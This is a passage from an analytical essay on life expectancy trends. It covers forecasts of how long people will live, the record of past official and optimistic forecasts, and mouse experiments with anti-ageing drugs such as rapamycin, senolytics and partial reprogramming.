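Slower improvement in death rates under age five accounts for 54% of the slowdown in life expectancy gains, and slower improvement under age 20 accounts for 70%. Preventing a death in infancy adds far more years than preventing one in old age, and many babies still died in the early twentieth century. Each cohort lost fewer babies than the one before, until by 2000 hardly any of these deaths were left to prevent. This part of the slowdown does not depend on a forecast, because even the youngest people in the study had already turned 20.

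In the last column, death rates at every age fall twice as fast as forecast. The over-60s then contribute 0.21 years per birth year, nearly double their contribution in the 1900–1938 cohorts, but the total across all ages is only 0.32. To restore the old Swiss pace, the over-60s would have to contribute about 0.4, more than four times their forecast contribution.

Progress against one disease at a time is very unlikely to achieve that. A treatment for ageing might, because people born in 2000 will not turn 60 until 2060 and almost all their risk of death is still ahead of them. Doubling the usual rate of improvement does not test this possibility, because it speeds up familiar progress without flattening the mortality curve. Andrade and colleagues say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit, and they include medical breakthroughs among the events that could upset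 the forecast.

Ashwin and Scott (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Later Life Mortality Trends and Implications for Longevity*, also project smaller gains in life expectancy, but see no sign of an approaching limit. Their model separates the most common age at death in later life from how steeply death rates rise towards that age. In the countries with the highest life expectancy, a rise in the most common age at death accounts for 86% of the gains since 1960. The steepness has barely changed, so people reach a given risk of death later than their grandparents did, but their risk then rises about as fast as it used to.

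### Regions that are still gaining

National averages can hide places that are still doing well. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. These are the average gains in life expectancy, in days per calendar year:

| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2000–09 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2000–09 | Women, 2010–19 |
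|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| All | 101 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Gains in life expectancy slowed most in the regions where it was lowest. The regions where it was highest, including parts of northern Italy, Switzerland and Spain, kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Bonnet and colleagues take these continued gains as evidence that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limits.

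Life expectancy in the top regions kept rising through all three decades, which counts against a ceiling at today's highest levels. But the gains never reached Olshansky's threshold of 0.3 years (about 110 days) a year, and women's gains fell by about a quarter between the 1990s and the 2010s. The researchers also picked the top tenth of regions afresh each year. The regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed, and others have replaced them. Men in the western part of inner London rose from 132nd place in 2005 to first in 2019, which may partly reflect changes in who lives there.

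The study's age breakdown is a bigger problem for Olshansky's explanation. Across all regions, women's risk of dying between 55 and 74 fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but only 0.7% in the 2010s. For men, the fall slowed from 2.0% to 1.2%. Between 75 and 84, the yearly fall barely changed for women, from 1.5% to 1.4%, and sped up for men, from 1.1% to 1.4%. If ageing were the main cause of the slowdown, progress should have stalled first among the oldest.

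Smoking, diet, alcohol and weaker progress against particular diseases fit this pattern better. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* shows that life expectancy grew more slowly after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, and that in many of them death rates from heart disease and cancer were falling much more slowly than before. Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, argues that a slowdown results from success, not from failing health care or bad habits. His argument is convincing for the end of gains from child survival, but much less so for the slowdown among Europeans in their sixties after 2005. Ordinary medicine and public health could still win back some of the progress lost in that group.

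Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024), in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, want forecasters to consider what would happen if whole countries followed their longest-lived groups. Olshansky objects that just because some people can run a mile in under four minutes doesn't mean the rest of us can. This comparison suits a record-holder like Jeanne Calment better than a region, whose life expectancy is an average over its whole population. But richer and healthier people may gather in the leading regions, so other regions may not be able to fully match their life expectancy.

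One paper, *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026), finds hints that improvement slows at the lowest death rates. It condenses each country's death rates in a given year into five scores, the first of which tracks the overall level of mortality. In data from 48 countries, that level falls at a fairly steady speed for a long time, then more slowly, and more slowly still at the lowest levels on record. Clark suggests that improvement may be heading towards zero, but calls the pattern only "suggestive". Gains in life expectancy start to shrink when it reaches about 65, far below any proposed biological limit, possibly because few child deaths are left to prevent. No country has reached the low death rates at which improvement might stop, so the pattern at those rates is guesswork.

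### A record without ageing treatments

Critics of Olshansky's paper mostly accept its numbers, but they object that nobody was using a treatment designed to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so the period cannot show what such a treatment would do. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, makes this point in an interview published by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation that works towards longevity escape velocity, says in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that Olshansky's paper shows large gains would need fundamental breakthroughs, but gives no grounds for calling such breakthroughs implausible in its title.

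The critics are right about this, and Olshansky and colleagues concede most of it. They write that the limits they describe "are not brick walls" and that it is hard to justify any numerical estimate of what future ageing treatments will add. Olshansky wants more money for research into such treatments. With the condition attached, the paper's main claim is close to a statement that ageing will limit life expectancy until somebody slows it. Estimating how likely that is, and when it might happen, requires evidence from biology and clinical trials.

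The records refute the claim that radical life extension is already under way. They also don't support the claim, made to clients by insurers and financial advisers, that most of today's children will live to 100. And they make it unlikely that some widely used drug has been greatly slowing ageing without anyone noticing, since a large effect should have begun to flatten the mortality curve by now.

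Death records since 1990 don't rule out a new kind of treatment arriving in 2040, because American death rates before 1936 didn't show that antibiotics were coming either. But the critics' argument gives no reason to expect such a treatment, and someone could make the same argument in any decade, whether or not one was close.

Timing also matters more for a forecast to 2050 than for one to 2100. A post on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for rejuvenation research, calls it foolish to bet against radical life extension with more than seventy years of the century left. But it also estimates that measuring how far new therapies extend healthy life in patients will take twenty years or more. On that timetable, the effect of a therapy that entered trials today would not be known until the late 2040s.

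### The dispute over a maximum lifespan

Researchers also disagree about whether there is an age that no human can pass. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that the maximum reported age at death had stopped rising in the mid-1990s, at around 115. Others think there is no fixed limit, because the risk of death eventually stops increasing. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) reviews this work and concludes that the risk rises until at least 105 and levels off later, perhaps around 109. Very long lives would then be extremely rare but not impossible. If the risk levelled off at 50% a year, about one in a thousand 110-year-olds would reach 120.

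Whether a study finds a maximum human lifespan can depend on its method. So few people live past 105 that researchers often fit a curve to deaths around 100 and extend it. The risk of death is still rising at 100, so one common formula, the generalized Pareto model, necessarily produces a finite maximum when fitted this way. *Is there a cap on longevity?* rejects extrapolations of this kind to 120 and beyond. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026), which covers everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022, does find signs of a finite limit, but the limit differs between social groups, which suggests that it is not a constant of human biology.

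Poor records make it even harder to tell whether the risk of death really levels off at the oldest ages. Most populations have fewer than ten deaths per birth cohort at each age above about 108, according to *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), and the registers it uses vary in quality and include ages that nobody has checked individually. With so few deaths, a few mistakes can create a false plateau. If a clerk records a 100-year-old as 110, the risk at 110 looks lower than it is, because a 100-year-old is more likely to survive the year. Researchers who use only validated ages avoid this problem but have very few cases. They also find that the risk becomes roughly constant at some point beyond 108, close to where *Rescheduled, not redefined* puts the start of the plateau for recent cohorts, so the plateau may well be real.

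National life expectancy forecasts barely depend on whether human lifespan has a fixed limit. At 2024 death rates, only about 2% of Americans would reach 100. Even if their risk of death stopped rising at 99, a strict limit of 115 years would lower American life expectancy by about two hours.

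## How past forecasts of lifespan turned out

People have published forecasts of life expectancy for about a century, and many of the target years have passed. Official statisticians mostly guessed too low until about 2010 and have mostly guessed too high since. When scientists named an upper limit on life expectancy, some population usually exceeded it within a few years. The few people who promised far longer lives by a date that has already come were wrong. In the table, "open" means the target year has not arrived.

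| Forecast | Made | Target year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official forecasts** | | | |
| Men in six European countries: 70–72 | Early 1970s | 2000 | 4 to 6 years too low |
| UK, average projection | 1971 onwards | 20 years ahead | Men 2.5 years too low, women 1.5 |
| American men, every annual forecast | 1982–2010 | 2010 | All too low |
| Japan, both sexes: 82.95 | 1997 | 2050 | Open, but already about 84.3 in 2025 |
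| UK: men 84, women 87.3 | About 2013 | 2037 | Open, but looks about 3 years too high |
| **Limits and trends** | | | |
| Actuary Louis Dublin: at most 64.75 | 1928 | None | Wrong before publication |
| Olshansky: at most 35 more years at age 50 | 1990 | None | Japanese women exceeded it in 1996 |
| Olshansky: at most about 85, both sexes | 1990 | None | Japan still below, Hong Kong slightly above |
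| Straight line through past records: about 91 for women in the leading country | 2002 | 2025 | Nearly 4 years too high |
| **Much longer lives** | | | |
| Futurist Ray Kurzweil: over 100 | 1999 | 2019 | Wrong by more than 12 years |
| Biologist Steven Austad: drugs against ageing likely | 2001 | About 2021 | No proven drug |
| De Grey: even chance of rejuvenating people | 2005 | About 2030 | Open |
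| Half of British babies born in 2000 reach 100 | 2009 | 2100 | Open, but looks unlikely |
| Austad: someone reaches 150 | 2000 | 2150 | Open |

### Official forecasts

ONS has compared the official British projections made since 1971 with what happened. After twenty years, life expectancy was on average 2.5 years higher than projected for men and 1.5 years higher for women. ONS now expects British men to gain three years by 2049 and women a little less, so the average error over twenty years is a large fraction of the expected gain.

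The average combines errors in opposite directions. From the 1980s to the 2000s, deaths among older people, especially men, fell faster than British actuaries expected, so their projections of lifespan were too low. Around 2011 the fall slowed sharply, and the projections then turned out too high, even before the pandemic. *Calibrating tomorrow* gives several reasons for the slowdown: doctors had already made many of the easier gains against heart disease and stroke, dementia was becoming more prominent, and health and care services were probably under strain after the financial crisis.

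ONS has cut its life expectancy projections substantially. *Life expectancy after age 65 'lower than expected'*, an article in the insurance magazine Cover, gives the official projection for 2037 at the time as 84 years for men and 87.3 for women. If life expectancy rises steadily between ONS's latest figures for 2024 and 2049, it will be only about 81 and 84.7 in 2037. Cohort projections have fallen further because they apply assumed improvements over a whole lifetime. In 2010 ONS projected that girls born in 2023 would live to about 95.5 on average and boys to 92.3. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports that the figures are now 90.0 and 86.7. The 2010 central projection for children born in 2023 was higher than today's high variant for those born in 2024.

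American forecasts went wrong in both directions too. Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared the forecasts for 2010 in the Trustees Reports from 1982 to 2010 with the actual figures. Every report put men's life expectancy too low. Some reports from the mid-1980s put women's too high by about as much, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. After 2000, the forecasts were too low for both sexes. Even the 2010 report's figures for that year were 0.6 years too low for men and 0.8 for women, which can happen because final death counts take three or four years. The Trustees' low-cost and high-cost scenarios gave a range around each forecast, but only one of the 29 ranges for men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the true figure.

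Actuaries at the Social Security Administration (2015) attribute their forecasting errors to following recent trends. They overestimated gains after the fast improvement before 1982 and underestimated them after the slow improvement from 1982 to 1999. From about 2013, their near-term projections showed quicker gains because improvement had been fast since 1999, but it had already slowed by then.

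Elsewhere in Europe the errors before 2000 were larger still. *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* (Keilman, 2018) examined forecasts from Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK. In the early 1970s, statisticians there expected men's life expectancy in 2000 to be between 70 and 72. By the late 1990s, when the figure was nearly known, they expected about 76. Men's life expectancy had risen very slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s, and in some countries it had fallen, so forecasters assumed that it would soon stop rising. Five of the six countries built a ceiling into their forecasts. Norway's 1990 forecast, for example, kept life expectancy constant after 2010. The forecasters did not foresee a long decline in deaths from heart disease.

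Keilman describes the cause as "assumption drag", a term from the 1970s for relying on recent data at the expense of the long-term trend. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the first years of a new trend look like a few unusual years. Richard Willets, a longevity specialist at the insurer Partnership, asked in the Cover article whether Britain's disappointing new figures were a "blip" or a "trend". According to the Government Actuary's Department, ONS lowered its long-term rate of improvement only after more than a decade in which British death rates fell more slowly than it had assumed. Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found no improvement over 25 years in the accuracy of official population forecasts for 14 European countries.

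Keilman's 2018 article shows the danger of correcting for decades of pessimism by forecasting higher. Between 1993 and 2018, Norway raised its forecast of men's life expectancy in 2050 from 79 years to 87. Keilman extended this run of upward revisions in a straight line to 97, and thought the true figure would probably be closer to 97 than to 87, which means at least 92. But in 2025, life expectancy was only 82.52 years even for Swedish men, who lead the world ranking in The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026). To reach 92 by 2050, Norwegian men would have to gain about 0.4 years per year from now on, well over the pace that Olshansky calls radical life extension.

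Mechanical extrapolation from a long period has a better record than judgement, at least in the United States. Lee (2000), in *The Lee-Carter Method for Forecasting Mortality, with Various Extensions and Applications*, reports that the method's projected gain in life expectancy for 1989–1997 closely matched the actual gain and was nearly twice what Social Security's actuaries had projected. Forecasts of American life expectancy in 1998 made with the method in any year since 1945 would have been off by less than two years. Both tests end before the slowdown, so they make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

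### Limits and the straight line

In 1928 Louis Dublin used American life tables to estimate the lowest death rate each age group could reach, and combined these rates to get a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. The American figure was then about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) collected this and later claimed limits. Those that had been exceeded by then, from Dublin's to Olshansky's of 1990, had lasted five years on average.

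The weak step in Dublin's method is estimating the lowest possible death rate. Nobody can observe this rate, so the forecaster has to infer it from the medicine of the day, and the resulting ceiling on life expectancy mostly reflects what doctors can do at the time. Dublin was open about this and assumed no "radical innovations".

Oeppen and Vaupel instead proposed that record life expectancy rises in a straight line. For each year since 1840, they took female life expectancy in the country where it was highest. This record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, by 0.243 years per calendar year, and a straight line fitted the data almost perfectly (r² = 0.992). If the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

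The record has since fallen well behind the line. Extended from 2001, the line reaches about 91 in 2025, but Japanese women were at 87.33 that year. They had gained about 0.1 years per year, less than half the predicted pace. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, argue that the line was never really straight. In their preliminary results the record rose by 0.31 years per year from 1870 to 1960, by 0.23 from then until 2009, and by 0.15 from 2009 to 2019. They leave out two doubtful sets of early data: Norway before 1860, where death registration was incomplete, and New Zealand's non-Maori population, a small group of unusually healthy and well-off immigrants. (The first figure to break Dublin's ceiling came from that same population, but many countries have passed 65 since.)

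Oeppen and Vaupel wrote in 2002 that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, the record should be rising more slowly, which it was not at the time. The rise has since slowed. This doesn't prove that a maximum is near, and Spijker and colleagues see no evidence of one, but it removes one of the main reasons for assuming that the record will keep rising at its earlier pace.

*The Frontier of Survival and the Actuarial Profession* (The Actuary, 2014) describes a conference in January 2014 at which Vaupel was still defending the line. He told critics that it already included breakthroughs nobody had foreseen. But the line stayed straight only because each new source of progress arrived before the previous one ran out. A treatment for ageing could be the next source, but the line doesn't show when it would come, or whether it would come in time to continue the trend.

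Some official forecasts did even worse than the line. In 1997 the Japanese government projected a life expectancy of 82.95 for men and women together in 2050, but the average of the two sexes was already about 84.3 in 2025. Another forecast, cited by Oeppen and Vaupel, extrapolated the fall in Japanese death rates since 1950 and gave 90.91 for 2050, with a 90% range from 87.64 to 94.18. Japanese life expectancy would now have to rise by 0.26 years per year to reach the middle of that range and by 0.13 to reach the bottom. The actual figure for 2050 will probably lie between the two forecasts, near the bottom of the range.

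### Olshansky's 1990 prediction

Olshansky and two colleagues published their own limits on life expectancy in the journal Science in 1990. They wrote that a 50-year-old should not expect to live more than 35 further years, a limit Japanese women passed in 1996. The paper's better-known limit is 85 years at birth, which the science writer Haycock describes as applying to men and women combined. Thirty-five years after publication, Japan is still just below 85 and every other large country is also below it, though the rich city of Hong Kong has edged past it.

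Olshansky correctly predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow. They fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Human Lifespan Might Be About to Hit a Ceiling, Experts Say*. Olshansky has said that the outcome is "exactly as we had predicted", but that is not true of the limit he predicted for life expectancy at age 50.

The 1990 limits, like the 2024 paper's conclusion, applied only if nobody found a way to control ageing itself. The fact that they have held so far is therefore evidence about the effects of ordinary medicine.

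### Forecasts of much longer lives

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described a 2019 in which life expectancy had risen to over 100. Life expectancy for Japanese women is still more than twelve years short of that. Kurzweil may have meant the prospects of people alive in 2019, which is closer to cohort life expectancy, but even that is only 90.2 for British girls born in 2024. He now expects longevity escape velocity in 2032.

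Aubrey de Grey's forecasts are harder to score because they were conditional on funding. In a 2005 talk, he said that well-funded scientists could, within about ten years, greatly extend the lives of mice that were already old. He gave even odds of doing something similar for people about fifteen years after that, around 2030. By 2015, neither the mouse result nor funding on the scale he wanted had arrived. According to The Actuary, by 2014 he was claiming that therapies for every main type of ageing damage already existed, though they were not ready for wide use. In 2021 he gave even odds of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036.

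The two milestones differ slightly, but if they are roughly comparable, de Grey's predicted date moved about six years later over sixteen years, while the expected wait shrank from 25 years to 15. This is a better record than always predicting a breakthrough 25 years away, but it measures only how de Grey's opinion changed.

In 2009, the demographer Kaare Christensen, Vaupel and two colleagues made the more cautious claim that most babies born since 2000 in rich countries would live to 100 if past progress continued. By their estimates, as reported by Spijker and colleagues, half of those born in 2000 would still be alive at 104 in Japan, 101 in the United States and 100 in Britain. Nobody can check this before 2100, but ONS now expects only 19.1% of British girls and 12.0% of boys born in 2024 to reach 100, although they will benefit from 24 more years of progress than the children of 2000.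 The 2009 claim extended the trend in death rates and did not assume any treatment for ageing, so the slowdown counts directly against it.

### The bet on a 150-year-old

The Herald reports that on 15 September 2000 Olshansky and Steven Austad, then at the University of Idaho, each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad had bet that someone would live to 150 by 2150, and Olshansky that the maximum human lifespan was 130. The winner's heirs will collect the money.

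Newswise's January 2001 press release, *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*, sets out the terms of the bet. Austad's candidate must be alive at 150 and have stayed aware of his or her surroundings. Three documents, such as a birth certificate or a marriage licence, should prove the candidate's age. If these are missing, the judges may use whatever scientific method exists by then. A major international scientific organisation will choose three scientists to settle the bet on 1 January 2150. If the winner has no living heirs, universities will receive the money. The pair doubled their stakes in 2016, and published estimates of the final sum include $200 million and $500 million.

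Anyone who is 150 on that date was born by the start of 2000, so anyone who could win the bet for Austad was already alive when the two signed the contract. The youngest candidates will turn 65 in about 2065, which leaves researchers a long time to develop a treatment. Austad needs only one person to reach 150, so he could win even if national life expectancy hardly changed. Olshansky could win even if somebody cured ageing in 2130, because a candidate would have to live to at least 130 to benefit, and very probably none would.

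In the press release, Austad also said that drugs, and perhaps gene therapy, to combat ageing were likely "within the next couple of decades". By 2021 no drug had been shown to slow ageing in people. Austad still expects to win, and thinks drugs that slow ageing will be the reason.

### What past errors mean for new forecasts

For forecasts of ten years or less, the main risk is a change in the trend that the latest data don't yet show. In the American reports from just before 2010, this led to errors of less than a year. British forecasts looking twenty years ahead were wrong by an average of 1.5 to 2.5 years, and European forecasts looking almost thirty years ahead were wrong by four to six years for men. These longer forecasts can be too high or too low. Someone who had studied the British record in 2010 would have found decades of underestimates and raised the forecast, just as life expectancy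 began to rise more slowly. The British and American comparisons give no final error for any official forecast that looked fifty years or more ahead.

Published ranges have also been too narrow. The American ranges almost always missed the actual figure after 2000, and Keilman and Pham (2004), in *Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts*, warn that experts who judge their own uncertainty tend to be overconfident. Forecasters should therefore base their ranges on the errors in past forecasts made equally far ahead, which are often larger than the gap between official variants.

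Even a range like that allows only for the kinds of surprise that have already happened. Heart disease, smoking, dementia and strained health services explain the known errors, and none was due to a treatment for ageing. So thirty years of official forecasts that were too low are no evidence that cures are coming. There is also no long series of breakthrough forecasts to compare with the official ones. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*, an official American survey, left out researchers who predicted extremely large falls in death rates, because their views depended on future breakthroughs and were more speculative.

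That leaves a handful of predictions that named a date, mostly from people known for their optimism. Kurzweil's and Austad's misses are a good reason not to trust a date just because a confident expert names it. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a treatment by 2050, since two people can be wrong about 2020 whether the breakthrough is ten years away or a hundred. The largest official error in the table, six years over almost three decades, is still smaller than the gain of about seven years from a single treatment that halved death rates at every adult age.

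## Animal experiments that slow or reverse ageing

Human death records come from people who never took a treatment for ageing, but researchers have tested such treatments on thousands of laboratory mice. Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice, the best of them by about a quarter, and one pair of drugs has lengthened the lives of females by about a third. These effects are large, but the treated mice still aged and died, typically less than ten months later than untreated mice. No treatment has come close to curing ageing in any mammal. Results in dogs and monkeys would be better evidence about people, but very few exist.

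### How a lifespan experiment works

Researchers randomly split mice into groups, give one group the treatment, usually in its food, and wait for the animals to die. This takes about three years with young mice. The researchers then compare the groups' median lifespans (the ages by which half of each group had died) and the ages by which 90% had died. A drug that prevented only early deaths would raise the median but hardly change the 90% figure, while a drug that slowed ageing should raise both.

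Such experiments can easily mislead because most laboratories use inbred strains, whose members are almost identical genetically, and a drug may only correct a weakness peculiar to one strain. These weaknesses can be severe. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* reports median lifespans ranging from 251 days in one strain to 964 in another.

The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has funded since the early 2000s, has the strongest design. Its mice descend from four inbred strains, so each animal has a different mixture of genes. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run every experiment in parallel, using food from the same batches. Together they typically give a drug to about 150 mice of each sex and leave nearly 300 of each sex untreated.

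*Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the 2018 and 2019 rounds, which show why three sites are worth the expense. Untreated males in the 2018 round had a median lifespan of 667 days in Maine and 794 in Texas. The mice had the same ancestry and food, yet the gap was 19%, and few drugs have an effect that large. Meclizine, a travel-sickness drug, lengthened males' median life by 8% across the pooled sites, but by 15% in Maine, 11% in Michigan and not at all in Texas. A single laboratory could have announced a clear success or a clear failure, depending on its location.

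### What the testing programme has found

The programme has tested 62 drugs, and about a quarter had positive effects, mostly in males, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*. The table gives changes in median lifespan, where "none" means no statistically significant change.

| Drug | Age at start | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, highest dose | 9 months | +23% | +26% |
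| Rapamycin, first trial | 20 months | +9% | +13% |
| Acarbose | 4 months | +22% | +5% |
| Canagliflozin | 7 months | +14% | None |
| Astaxanthin | 12 months | +12% | None |
| Meclizine | 12 months | +8% | None |
| Fisetin | 20 months | None | None |
| 4-phenylbutyrate | 9 months | None | −2% |

Rapamycin, a drug doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs, is the programme's best result. It blocks mTOR, a protein that drives cell growth when nutrients are plentiful. In *Bench to bedside*, a review of the drug, Lamming (2026) counts at least twelve other research groups that have tested its effect on mouse lifespan, and calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind. It works in both sexes and when treatment starts at 20 months, which is already old for a mouse.

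*Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci* covers two experiments with a total of almost 2,000 genetically diverse female mice. Even rapamycin, given from 16 months of age, did not raise median lifespan, although the treated mice had about a quarter less risk of death from then on. Mice that ate 30% less food than usual lived 26% longer in one experiment and 18% longer in the other. Scientists have known about this effect for almost a century, and most drugs still do not match it.

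Acarbose is a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch. The original trial, *Acarbose, 17-α-estradiol, and nordihydroguaiaretic acid extend mouse lifespan preferentially in males*, found a large gain in lifespan in male mice and a small one in females. *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan* reports that canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, extended lifespan only in males. Nobody has a good general explanation for these sex differences, so we don't know whether men and women would differ in the same way.

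The list of failures is longer. It includes the blood-pressure drug candesartan and, according to *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice*, nicotinamide riboside, which many people buy as an anti-ageing supplement. Scientists had proposed each compound tested because earlier work suggested it might help, but about three in four failed, which is worth remembering when a single laboratory announces a new candidate.

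### Combining drugs

Two drugs might have additive benefits if they act on different processes. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues tested this with rapamycin and trametinib, a skin-cancer drug that blocks another growth pathway (*The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, 2025). They treated mice from six months of age, in groups of 98 to 121, and gave rapamycin only every other week to limit its side effects.

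| Treatment | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | +10.2% | +7.2% |
| Rapamycin in alternate weeks | +16.6% | +17.4% |
| Both | +27.4% | +34.9% |

The longest-lived mice also lived longer by similar amounts, so the two treatments together did more than prevent early deaths. The treated mice also had less inflammation and fewer liver tumours.

The combination's advantage over rapamycin alone may be smaller than it looks. Lamming's review lists a 2024 experiment in which mice of the same strain took the same dose of rapamycin every week. Males lived 28.6% longer and females 25.0% longer. For males, adding trametinib to rapamycin given only in some weeks did no better than giving rapamycin alone every week. These results come from separate experiments, but the untreated mice lived almost equally long in both.

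Results for other combinations are mixed. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reported a benefit from rapamycin with acarbose. Rapamycin with metformin, a common diabetes drug, lengthened life by up to 26% in females and 23% in males. Lamming also describes metformin's effect as additive, but *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* notes that these gains were not significantly larger than those from the same dose of rapamycin alone.

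The programme's fifteen or so successful drugs could form about a hundred pairs, and each pair would need a three-year experiment, so researchers are looking for an earlier signal. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study of male mice that took one of four successful drugs or ate 40% less. After eight months, long before any difference in survival, a machine-learning model could distinguish treated from untreated mice by the small molecules in their blood and organs. If the signal also identifies life-extending drugs that scientists have not yet tested for lifespan, it could shorten the search in mice from years to months, but it would not show that any of those drugs work in people.

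### Killing senescent cells

The best evidence that senescent cells shorten life comes from mice genetically engineered to carry a "suicide gene" that becomes active only in cells with p16, a marker of senescence. Injecting the mice with a compound then kills those cells and spares the rest. *Metformin's Mechanisms in Attenuating Hallmarks of Aging and Age-Related Disease* describes the method in fast-ageing mice. In 2016 Darren Baker, Jan van Deursen and their colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used it in normally ageing mice from the age of one year, and median lifespan rose by 24% in one strain and 27% in another.

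People don't carry the suicide gene, so a treatment needs drugs that target senescent cells without it. In 2018 another Mayo Clinic team gave mice aged 24 to 27 months dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, together with quercetin, a compound found in many plants. The experiment used about 160 mice, including the untreated ones. The treated mice lived 36% longer than the untreated mice, counting from the start of treatment, which made their whole lives about 6% longer.

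Fisetin, another plant compound, looked promising after a small trial in which the eight treated mice had a median lifespan of 30 months and the eight untreated mice 27 months. The testing programme then gave fisetin to 292 male and 278 female mice, half of them continuously and half for three days in every fourteen. Neither schedule lengthened life in either sex.

This is strong evidence against fisetin in food at that dose, but weak evidence against senolytics in general. Harrison and colleagues found that fisetin had not lowered the p16 marker in the liver, kidney or brain, and they could not reliably detect the drug in the animals' blood. They wanted to learn whether removing senescent cells lengthens life, but could not because the drug removed none. The evidence for senolytics still comes from the two Mayo Clinic experiments, and the larger gain came from a genetic method that doctors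 cannot use.

### Partial reprogramming

Rapamycin slows ageing at best, while partial reprogramming is an attempt to reverse it. Researchers can breed mice with extra copies of the reprogramming genes that work only while the mice drink water containing doxycycline, an antibiotic. Or they can inject ordinary mice with harmless viruses that carry the genes into their cells. Only the second method could become a treatment for people. The viruses have room for little DNA, so researchers usually leave out one of the four genes, c-Myc, which can also cause cancer.

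The first lifespan result came in 2016 from mice with a mutation that causes very fast ageing in children. Researchers switched on all four reprogramming genes for two days a week, and median lifespan rose from 18 weeks to 24, according to *Reprogramming*. Normal mice live for more than two years, so even the treated mice died very young. The treatment may have countered damage from the mutation and had little effect on ordinary ageing. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy* reports that a single two-and-a-half-week treatment early in life lengthened life by 15% in mice with a milder version of the disease, which otherwise live about 35 weeks.

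There are fewer results in normal mice. *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation* describes an experiment in which seven to ten months of treatment made the chemistry of several tissues look younger, but the scientists did not report lifespans. In another experiment, middle-aged mice did better on memory tests after treatment but did not live longer.

One experiment did lengthen the lives of normal mice. Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues injected 124-week-old males with viruses carrying three of the genes, and switched the genes on every other week (*Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, 2024). The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for the untreated mice, and were less frail. Most of the scientists worked for Rejuvenate Bio, a company that develops gene therapies. The experiment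 used only males of one inbred strain, and the untreated mice received salt water instead of an empty virus. Another laboratory needs to replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

The work on eyesight is more convincing because several experiments support the same conclusion. *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors* describes how the same three genes, delivered to nerve cells at the back of the eye, let damaged fibres regrow and restored vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming* that the genes can stay active in the eye for more than 20 months without causing tumours. The first trial in people also targets the eye, which is unusually easy to treat because it is enclosed and a small injection reaches the right cells. Success there would therefore be little evidence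 that the treatment could work in the heart or the brain.

Tumours are the main danger elsewhere in the body. Leaving all four genes on for weeks produces teratomas, growths containing a mix of tissues, in many organs. In one experiment, even when the genes were switched off after a week, tumours appeared in the pancreas, liver and kidney two to three weeks later. Jo and colleagues note that old and injured muscle is more prone to teratomas than young muscle, which is a problem for a treatment meant for old people. Cano Macip's team saw no obvious teratomas with three genes, but their mice lived only a few months after the injection.

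### Total and remaining lifespan

Headlines about treatments for very old animals usually give the gain in remaining life. In the reprogramming experiment, that gain was 109%. The steps below show what it means for the whole life of a mouse:

1. Treatment began at 124 weeks.
2. Untreated mice lived another 8.9 weeks, to about 133 weeks.
3. Treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks, to 142.5.
4. Remaining life therefore rose from 8.9 to 18.5 weeks, which is more than double.
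5. Total life rose from 133 to 142.5 weeks, or 7%.

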